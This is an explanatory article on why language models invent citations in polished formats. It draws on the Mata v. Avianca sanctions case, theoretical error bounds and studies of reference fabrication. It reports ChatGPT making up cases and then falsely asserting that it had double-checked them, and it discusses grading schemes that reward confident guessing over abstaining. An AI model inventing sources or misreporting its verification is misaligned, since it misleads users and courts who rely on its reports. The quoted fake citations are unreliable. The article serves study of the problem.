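# Why language models fabricate in authoritative-looking formats

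## What a fabricated authority looks like

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting it piece by piece. When a user asks for sources, these assistants sometimes supply court cases, journal articles or reference numbers that do not exist. Hallucination usually means any plausible false statement from a language model, including wrong details about real sources. Fabrication is a narrower term for output that names a source, quotation or fact that does not exist. Fabricated sources often have the correct professional form, down to the abbreviations and volume numbers, so a reader who knows the form may believe they are real.

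The best-known example comes from Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit in a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador, and he sued the airline. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy stops that clock. His firm's research service would not let him search federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. The brief that his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed in March 2023 quoted at length from this decision of a federal appeals court:

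*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

No court decided such a case. Avianca's lawyers could not find it, and neither could the judge, P. Kevin Castel. When he ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce a copy, Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated part of an opinion, and they filed it. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Castel checked the invented opinion against the public record and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

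### The citation, field by field

An American case citation shows where to find a decision. After the names of the parties, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts. The brackets give the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year.

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is an invented case, although China Southern is a real airline. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk told Judge Castel that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, a real New York case from 2008, is unrelated to the fake. Both names begin with "Varghese v. China", which may be a coincidence.

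The cited page exists, but it belongs to a different case. Page 1339 falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins at page 1291 and comes from the appeals court for the District of Columbia. The citation's year fits its volume, but its court doesn't match the case on that page. In *Memorandum of Law*, written in Schwartz's defense, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023) quote a ChatGPT reply that gives a different year, 2009, for the fabricated case, unless the error is their own.

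The opinion that ChatGPT generated afterwards adds more fields, including a docket number (the court's own file number) and the names of three judges. The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to a different case, *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Both fields still follow the pattern of a genuine Eleventh Circuit opinion. Grant (2026), in *Akerlund v. Atlas Air*, has the number 24-11033 and names its three judges in a line beginning "Before". Two of the judges named in the fake, Adalberto Jordan and Robin Rosenbaum, do sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The third, Patrick Higginbotham, is a real judge on the Fifth Circuit. His presence is odd but possible, because appeals courts do borrow judges from one another.

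The fake opinion also cites precedents. Castel looked up six that do not exist as cited and found other decisions at the volume and page numbers given.

| Citation inside "Varghese" | What the reporter has there | What agrees |
|---|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | First page, court, year |
| *Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley*, 556 F.2d 709 (4th Cir. 1977) | Year |
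| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief Eleventh Circuit orders in other cases | Court |
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, 772 F.3d 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) | Court, year |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, 516 F.3d 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) | Court, year |
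| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th LLC*, a New York bankruptcy court's decision of 2005 that begins at 330 B.R. 455 | Year |

It is unsurprising that these addresses lead somewhere, because the reporters are full and almost any page number within range will land inside some decision. Docket numbers run in sequence, so they also match real files. The agreement between fields is more informative. An earlier order, *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023), had already noted that three of the addresses belong to Eleventh Circuit cases from the stated year. The Federal Reporter prints decisions from thirteen courts, so random combinations of volume, court and year would mostly be wrong. ChatGPT had evidently learned which volumes go with which years. It may also have learned whole strings such as "738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984)" and attached them to the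 wrong names, but six citations are too few to settle this.

Two of the six case names are real. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* in 1996, at 516 U.S. 217, and a New York appeals court decided *In re BDC 56 LLC* in 2003, at 330 F.3d 111. Neither decision discusses the bankruptcy question. Both fake citations use the correct volume number, 516 or 330, but the wrong series of case reports.

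Other precedents in the opinion have correct names and reporter references but do not support the claims attached to them. These misgrounded citations pass a check that only confirms the case exists. One, *In re Rimstat*, is about punishing lawyers for misconduct. Another, the Supreme Court's *El Al v. Tseng*, does not contain the words the fake opinion quotes from it.

The other invented opinions in the brief follow the same pattern. The citation for "Petersen v. Iran Air" has the opening page number, court and year of a real decision about a marine services company, and its docket number belongs to a third case. The opinion also cites itself as precedent.

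The reasoning is much worse than the citations. "Varghese" begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes Anish Varghese's complaint that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another. The text opens quotation marks without closing them and ends without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish", but acknowledged that the fake decisions had traits "superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions".

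### Frame and slot

The frame of a citation is the parts that convention fixes, such as the "v.", the order of the fields, the "F.3d", and the brackets around the court and year. A slot is a place in the frame that only one value correctly fills, such as a docket number or an author's name. Anyone who has read a few thousand citations can reproduce the frame for any case, but filling the slots correctly requires knowledge of that specific case. The "Varghese" citation has a faultless frame, but no values could correctly fill its slots because the case doesn't exist.

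The slots in a citation partly depend on one another. Volume 925 of the third series implies 2019, and the name of a court narrows the possible judges to a short list. General familiarity with the law reports can therefore make an entry plausible without making it right, and it accounts for most of what looks impressive in "Varghese". The format is also easier to maintain in a one-line citation, which has a few parts in a rigid order, than in a judicial opinion of several pages, which has to keep its plaintiff the same person throughout.

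A reader can check an authority's format by eye but has to look up the details that fill it. In a sworn declaration reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, Schwartz listed what had convinced him: case captions, judges "from the correct locations", detailed facts and analysis that sounded authentic. A fabricated case can have all of these. Castel attached the fake opinion to his order as an exhibit, and according to UNC Law Library, the two main American legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first added its full text to their databases and linked the citations in it.

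### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The program adds one token, feeds the longer text back in and repeats. This is next-token prediction, and it makes the probability of a whole answer a product of small steps:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

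A language model assigns nearly all its probability to "Cir." after "(11th" in a legal citation, because hardly anything else follows it. A page number must follow "925 F.3d", but a model that has no particular case to recall can only spread its probability over many numbers.

Sampling is the step that picks a token. The program usually draws at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The drawn token then stays fixed for all later steps. A page number that had a 90 percent probability looks the same on the screen as one that had a 0.2 percent probability.

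The programmer Willison (2023) describes this variation in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. When he asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of "Varghese", the same prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes an apology that it could find no information about the case. The apology is an abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer or says that the information is missing or not known.

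The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it predicts a huge body of text well. The model learns to predict the next token as somebody wrote it, with no separate label for whether the sentence was true. After this stage, the model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for getting things right. ChatGPT met Schwartz's requests for cases with a bright "Certainly!", a manner that assistants learn in post-training.

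ChatGPT was answering closed-book, using only what its parameters had retained from training, without searching or consulting documents. Schwartz had thought it was a "super search engine". Many assistants can now search the web, which changes the task, but closed-book answers show most clearly what a model does when it lacks a fact.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. The confidence may be a stated percentage or a probability computed from the model. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. Calibration alone does not prevent fabrication. A model could have 3 percent confidence in its best guess at a page number, be right about 3 percent of the time, and still print the guess. It would also need a rule or habit of saying "I don't know" when its confidence is low.

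### What needs explaining

Next-token prediction may explain why models get the form right even when they invent the content, since a format recurs in thousands of documents while the details that fill it may appear in one or none. This is only a suggestion so far, and supporting it requires a theory of which facts a model can and cannot learn from text, as well as tests in which models have to produce references from memory.

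A model's ability to write fluent, well-formed text does not explain why it invents a case instead of abstaining. The same system that produced the fakes also gave Willison a fluent, well-formed apology. Possible reasons for the invention include the text of the request, the habits instilled by post-training and the way developers score answers.

A fabricated authority can show no sign of doubt even when the user questions it. Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and in the transcript in the AI Incident Database's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023), it answered yes. Asked for its source, it apologized for the confusion and replied that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Willison objected that ChatGPT could not double-check anything and that the phrase is simply a common reply to such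 a question. The model may have no internal signal that separates invented cases from real ones, or it may have one that does not affect the text. The output would look the same either way, so finding out which is true requires measurements inside the model.

Language models may produce docket numbers and reporter citations because a request for case law implies a format that includes them, and the model fills in that format as it would a recipe or a limerick. If so, all three questions wrongly assume that models seek out the most authoritative format available and add these details to make an answer more imposing, whether or not anyone wanted them.

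The chat history in Mata v. Avianca suggests that ChatGPT fabricated cases because it was asked for them. Schwartz first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the statute of limitations, and it gave a general discussion that cited no cases. It supplied citations after he typed "provide case law" and "show me more cases". Judge Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up." But this is one conversation with one early system, and it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency towards authoritative-looking formats. ChatGPT could have answered the request for case law with a loose remark about what courts tend to hold, but it produced full citations with long, favorable quotations.

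Court records are also poor evidence on this question, even though UNC Law Library had counted 1,058 American cases involving improper use of AI in filings by June 2026. A lawyer has nothing to file if a chatbot apologizes instead of giving a citation, and will probably throw away a citation that is obviously garbled. The fabrications that reach a judge have already convinced someone, so they will look more polished than what models typically produce. A fair test has to count the refusals and clumsy failures too, and to vary the format of the request while keeping the model's knowledge of the subject constant.

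## Statistical theory: conventions can be learned, arbitrary facts often cannot

Statistical theory distinguishes what a model can learn as a rule, like a citation's frame, from what it must have seen, like the contents of the citation's slots. Two papers use this distinction to derive a minimum error rate for pretrained models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives the minimum from a count of rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know", and offers an explanation of why the problem remains after post-training.

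### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which can be worked out from a rule, from arbitrary facts, which can only be known from a record. Anyone who understands numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair before. Their example of an arbitrary claim is that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, since people do write such sentences. But if a program generates the whole sentence from the same probabilities, the sentence is almost certainly false.

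How often this happens depends on how much is missing from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate what is missing from the data alone, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a fifth of the sightings in a naturalist's notebook are of species she recorded only once, about a fifth of her future sightings will be of species not yet in the notebook. Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to facts and proved that a model's rate of false statements about arbitrary facts is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are usually small.

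The result depends on the model being calibrated over whole statements, meaning that the probability it gives to a group of statements matches how often they appear in real text. A calibrated model therefore sets aside some probability for true statements that were not in its training data. Because it cannot distinguish these from unseen false statements, which are far more numerous, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

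### The "Is-It-Valid" problem

Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by comparing the task of writing statements with the task of judging them. They divide a set of plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The judging task, called Is-It-Valid, is to label each test string as valid or as an error. Half of the test strings come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are picked at random from E.

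Any language model can do this task, because it gives every string a probability. If |E| is the number of possible errors, the rule is to answer "valid" when the model's probability for a string is above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The bound ties the model's record as a judge to its record as a writer:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes.
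- err_iiv is the share of test strings that the model labels wrongly in the Is-It-Valid task.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. For one person's birthday it is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid.
- δ measures miscalibration. Let A be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the gap between the model's total probability for A and the share of real text that falls in A.

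The proof starts with err_iiv, which is measured on an equal mix of real text and errors. Doubling it gives the share of real text outside A plus the share of all errors inside A. Every error in A has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors in A is no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them. The share of real text outside A is within δ of the probability that the model writes something outside A. That probability covers both errors and valid strings. Each of these valid strings has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they contribute at most |V|/|E|. The probabilities of errors inside and outside A add up to err, so 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

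When nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, a classifier does little better than chance, and err_iiv approaches one half. The lower bound on err then approaches 1, unless δ is large.

A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, apply the formula to a model that always replies "I don't know". It never errs, but its miscalibration, δ, is close to 1, because most real text is something else. A model that only repeated its training text would never err either, and its miscalibration would equal the share of true text it had not seen.

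Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It trains a model to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a piece of real text x. Whenever δ is above zero, multiplying all the probabilities in A by some common factor and rescaling the total to one would lower the loss, so a model with a large δ has an easy improvement left to make. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, which fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

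### The singleton rate

For arbitrary facts, the bound simplifies to the singleton rate, which is the fraction of training examples of a given kind whose fact appears exactly once in the training data. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated model's error rate is at least this high. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 percent, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

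The errors fall on people whom the training data never mentioned. By Turing's estimate, a singleton rate of 20 percent means that about 20 percent of future birthday questions will concern such people. The facts seen once only help estimate this share, and the model may remember them perfectly well. For people it has never seen, the model can only guess among 365 dates, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365, which gives an overall error rate of 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent. The theorem's corrections lower this figure, but they shrink as the training data grows. With perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 18 percent for a hundred million training examples, but no minimum for a thousand.

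Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. When they asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different one, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. The real dissertation dates from 2001. All three titles, including "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", could pass for that of a computer science thesis.

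Simulations support the link between rare facts and errors. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved the hallucination rate.

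The theorems do not depend on how the model works inside. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) compared models that use attention, as most current language models do, with models that replace it, all trained on the same text. The largest models of the two kinds each answered 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly, and both gave wrong answers to the same 182. Scores that close to zero could hide a small difference, but replacing attention clearly did not eliminate the wrong answers.

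### From birthdays to citations

Neither of the two main papers analyzes court citations, so applying the theory to them is an inference. A citation's format is like spelling or grammar in that a few rules cover it, and every brief and judgment in the training data supplies more examples of those rules. Horokh and Rizzo compare conventions with arbitrary facts using the VC dimension, which reflects how many examples a learner may need and is lower for grammar than for birthdays.

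A docket number is mostly arbitrary, like a birthday. In "18-13694" the first two digits give the year, which a model can learn to match to the rest of the citation. The other five depend on the order in which the clerk's office opened its files, so a model can't predict them from the parties' names or the subject of the dispute.

Some slots fall between learnable conventions and arbitrary facts. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue that science has enough structure to make some unseen statements more likely to be true than others, whereas Kalai and Vempala assume that all are equally likely. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and the models made more correct new proposals when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. In their account, discoveries and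 hallucinations both come from the probability a model gives to unseen statements, so if half of the promising candidates are true, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery. Citations also have some of this structure. A model that has learned which volumes go with which years can guess the year of an unfamiliar case far better than chance.

The singleton bound is weaker for references than the comparison with birthdays suggests. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors and institutions advertise their publications, so most references to books and articles appear many times on the web. Pretraining therefore gives no statistical reason to invent them. Leading cases presumably recur just as often, though an obscure decision's docket number may appear only once or twice. Models are notorious for inventing references anyway, so something else must contribute. Kalai and Vempala suggest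 limited capacity.

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that has seen every true fact of some kind, has limited memory to store them, and must give a confidence score to any statement of that kind. They prove that, when true facts are rare among plausible statements, the model's optimal strategy under the usual training loss is to give high confidence to all the true statements and the same high confidence to a fraction of the false ones.

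In the simplest case, a model accepts every true fact and needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory for each one, where ε is the fraction of false statements it also accepts. Cutting ε from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the memory needed from 6.6 to 10 bits per fact, and no finite amount of memory brings ε to zero when the false statements are unlimited. Guo and Li saw the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in language models they fine-tuned on ISBNs, the identifying numbers of books. Their theory bears on fabrication only indirectly, because it concerns judging statements and an assistant has to write them.

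A request for a summary of "Varghese" is different because a true answer never existed. Kalai and Vempala give a similar example, a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". Their theorem doesn't cover prompts, but they expect that prompts unlike the training text may make hallucination more likely.

### Why the theory presupposes correct form

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible strings, which they divide into valid strings and errors. A citation with its fields in a nonsensical order belongs to neither group. They justify excluding nonsense because the best models rarely write it. The bound still holds if nonsense is added as a third category, but it then applies to nonsense and errors together, so a model could meet it by writing only nonsense.

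A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from the two words before it. Kalai and Vempala note that such models are naturally calibrated from one token to the next, yet hallucination was not a major problem for them because they mostly generated gibberish. Modern models have learned the rules well enough to avoid gibberish, so their remaining mistakes are well-formed. The theorem predicts a rate of failure, and the failures look polished because of everything else the model has learned.

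### Why the likeliest token still fills the slot

The chain rule multiplies next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole answer, but it doesn't specify how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. In random sampling, a setting called temperature, T, controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two page numbers have probabilities of 4 and 2 percent. At T = 1 the first is twice as likely as the second, and at T = 0.5 it is four times as likely. As T approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

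Lowering the temperature doesn't help a model that has no page number to recall. In real text, "925 F.3d" is almost always followed by a number, except where lawyers leave a blank for a decision not yet in print. The model may therefore assign nearly all the probability to numbers, but no more than 4 percent to any single page. "I am not sure of the page" gets almost none, because people do not write that in the middle of a citation. Greedy decoding then prints the most likely page, even if its probability is only 4 percent, so a model can fabricate at temperature zero. Other common methods sample only from the most likely tokens, which discards any rare expression of doubt and keeps the numbers.

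A model is more likely to apologize at the start of an answer, when it can still open with either "Certainly!" or "I could not find". A small difference in the first few tokens can determine whether the user sees a fake or an apology, which would explain why Willison got both from one prompt.

### Commitment and snowballing errors

A language model can't change a token after generating it, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly said no and factored it as 13 × 745, but in a separate session it correctly denied that 13 is a factor. About 96 percent of the time, GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" before doing any of the work, then wrote a justification to match. When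 shown their own false justifications separately, GPT-4 recognized 87 percent of them as false and ChatGPT recognized 67 percent. Telling the models to think step by step before answering made them much more accurate.

By analogy, once a model has written a case name and "925 F.3d", it is committed to adding a page number, a court and a year. If a user then asks for the opinion, the invented citation in the conversation makes a matching opinion a likely continuation. The analogy is imperfect because GPT-4 had information that contradicted its factorization, while a model that invents a case may have no information that contradicts the invention.

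Sadi and colleagues tested how an early error about obscure facts of this kind affects what a model writes next. They collected 111 answers from three assistants in which a wrong fact led to further claims, then replaced the wrong fact and let the model continue. Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5 to 48.1 percent, and inserting a different wrong fact reduced it about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got only 2 of the 111 right. The first error therefore influenced later claims, but it almost never overrode a correct fact the model had stored. The study is small, and one model with 7 billion parameters supplied 72 of the answers.

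Their comparison of architectures also shows how strongly existing text can influence a model's answers. They planted false statements, such as a wrong capital city, in short passages. In 31-line passages, attention models with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 93 percent of the time, even when they had learned the right answer. These were small pretrained models without post-training, and the researchers had shown them examples of answering only from the text, so the figure may not carry over to assistants.

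Kalai and Vempala deny that producing one token at a time is a statistical cause of hallucination. Any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as a chain of next-token probabilities, so a model with unlimited computing power could take every possible ending into account before choosing its first word. Real models do a limited amount of computation per token, so committing to early words adds to any errors that missing facts already cause.

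### How grading rewards a guess

The bounds apply to pretrained models, and post-training could in principle remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They think hallucination persists because of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

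Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance, for example, averages 0.1 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations.

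They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability c of being right then scores c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The 10 percent guess then scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, while abstaining scores zero.

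| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 10% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Stating the threshold matters because the best behavior depends on it. A model that is 80 percent sure should answer at t = 0.75 and abstain at t = 0.9. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a cautious model will score higher than a bold one under some penalties and lower under others.

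Horokh and Rizzo report a small experiment on this incentive. They asked each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the same factual questions twice and kept an answer only if the two attempts agreed. This reduced hallucinations but also lost some correct answers, so it lowered the models' scores when the prompt did not state the scoring rules. When the prompt did state them and offered partial credit for abstaining, the more cautious versions scored higher. They also mention that in 2026 Anthropic used an evaluation that subtracts a point for each error. Such a test still rewards a model for guessing when it is more than 50 percent sure.

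This shows that common tests reward guessing, but not how much they contribute to any model's fabrication. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different grading rules, although other researchers have since trained models with rewards for calibration. Most of the common tests grade short answers or code, so the result about guessing does not directly explain why a model invents a case in the middle of a legal argument.

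### Whether errors are inevitable

Some theorists argue that every language model must hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use a diagonal argument. They list all the models, then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. Every model therefore gets something wrong. But this construction chooses the truth to defeat the models, and courts don't choose case numbers that way. It also counts a refusal as a failure and doesn't show how common failures are. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) considers frequency in an abstract setting where an algorithm has to generate valid strings of an unknown language. For some collections of languages, every algorithm fails, however many errors it is allowed. These are worst cases, so we can infer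 little from them about law reports.

In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 paper, OpenAI takes the opposite position that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is true of a trivial system with a fixed list of answers. But a large model has to distinguish what it has learned from what merely resembles it, and Guo and Li give a reason to doubt that it always can. If a model gives some false statements the same confidence as true ones, no confidence threshold can separate them. A stricter threshold reduces false claims but also rejects more true ones, unless the model gets more memory for the facts or can look them up.

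### The choice of genre

These theorems all start from a given set of possible outputs, and none explains why a model chooses one genre of answer over another. For example, a general remark about how courts tend to rule is as plausible as a full citation and much harder to get wrong. The Is-It-Valid bound gives no reason to expect the citation instead.

Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn". A test that requires the exact date gives no credit for the season, so training towards such tests could favor precise answers over vague ones. But their formal analysis covers only valid answers, errors and abstentions, not hedging or the omission of details.

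## Tests that ask models for references and cases from memory

Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for pretrained models to invent most references. Researchers have since asked many models for references from memory and looked up the answers. Their results show how often models fabricate, which parts of a reference they get wrong, and whether the errors mainly involve works that few other documents mention.

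### Early measurements

Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent, according to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). The fabricated references often attached real authors' names to titles that do not exist. Naser also reports that Linardon and colleagues found GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

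*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and asked four models factual questions about them. On questions with a recorded answer, hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause these errors.

In one test, Dahl and colleagues gave models the name of a case and asked for its citation. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 62 percent of Supreme Court citations wrong, 73 percent of appeals court citations and 61 percent of district court citations. PaLM 2, a Google model, got essentially every appeals and district court citation wrong. When the prompt included three worked examples, GPT-4's error rate on district court citations fell to 27 percent, which is surprisingly low for the most obscure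 cases. Refusals may account for some of the fall, because the researchers did not count them as hallucinations, although they describe refusals as rare overall.

Another question gave a case's name and citation and asked which court had decided it. GPT-4 made no mistakes on Supreme Court cases, because only Supreme Court decisions appear in the series abbreviated "U.S." The series name doesn't identify the court for cases in the Federal Reporter, which covers 13 courts, or the Federal Supplement, which covers 94. GPT-4 was wrong 49 percent of the time on Federal Reporter cases and 83 percent of the time on Federal Supplement cases.

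The models were also more accurate on famous cases. Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. Among Supreme Court cases, they fell sharply for the most prominent tenth, measured by how central each case is in the citation network. The oldest and newest decisions produced the most errors. Prominence did not fully explain the errors, since the models did worst on the appeals court for the District of Columbia, which lawyers consider especially influential.

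Wrong answers were often famous names. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 named Justice McLean too often. The models also tended to accept false premises. When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled, they often gave a year. Llama 2 rejected nearly all such premises, but sometimes by denying that a real case or justice existed.

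### Twenty-six models and 69 biomedical passages

The broadest recent test covers models released between March 2023 and May 2026. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They asked each model for the complete missing reference, including the title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number (from the main index of medical papers) or a DOI (a permanent code that publishers assign to articles). The models could not search the web.

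Topaz and colleagues looked up every title in four databases. They called a reference fabricated if its title matched no paper, and verifiable if the title was real and at least one identifier led to that paper. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent gave a fabricated reference and 30.9 percent gave a verifiable one. Another 12.0 percent gave a real title without a working identifier, and in 1.7 percent the model declined to answer. Fabrication ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral that produced no verifiable references. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3 percent of their responses.

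Finding a real paper was easier than describing it correctly. Among the verifiable references, the journal was right 97.1 percent of the time and the year 95.8 percent, but the author list only 51.7 percent. The model usually gave the correct first author and then invented the coauthors. Models that found real papers equally often differed greatly in how often they got the author list right.

| Model | Verifiable references (% of responses) | Correct author list (% of verifiable references) |
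|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.1 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4 | 21.6 |

The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every field right in only 54.6 percent of its responses. Across all the models, the figure was 14.9 percent.

The invented coauthors are significant because they were avoidable. A writer who knows only the first author can honestly add "et al.", and Topaz and colleagues gave full credit for that. However, the prompt asked for a complete reference, which may have discouraged the abbreviation.

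Some references with real titles had identifiers from unrelated papers, much as the docket number in "Varghese" belonged to another case. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

Fifty of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference when they were published. For these, the models were asked for a paper that didn't exist, although a real paper might still support the passage. Adjusting for the mix of passages made little difference to the results. The models rarely repeated the published fakes, so they were making up new references rather than copying fakes from their training data. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched.

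Claude Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate largely because it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time, with the response that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. When it answered, 21.3 percent of its references were fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9 percent of the time, and the other 24 models declined less than 3 percent.

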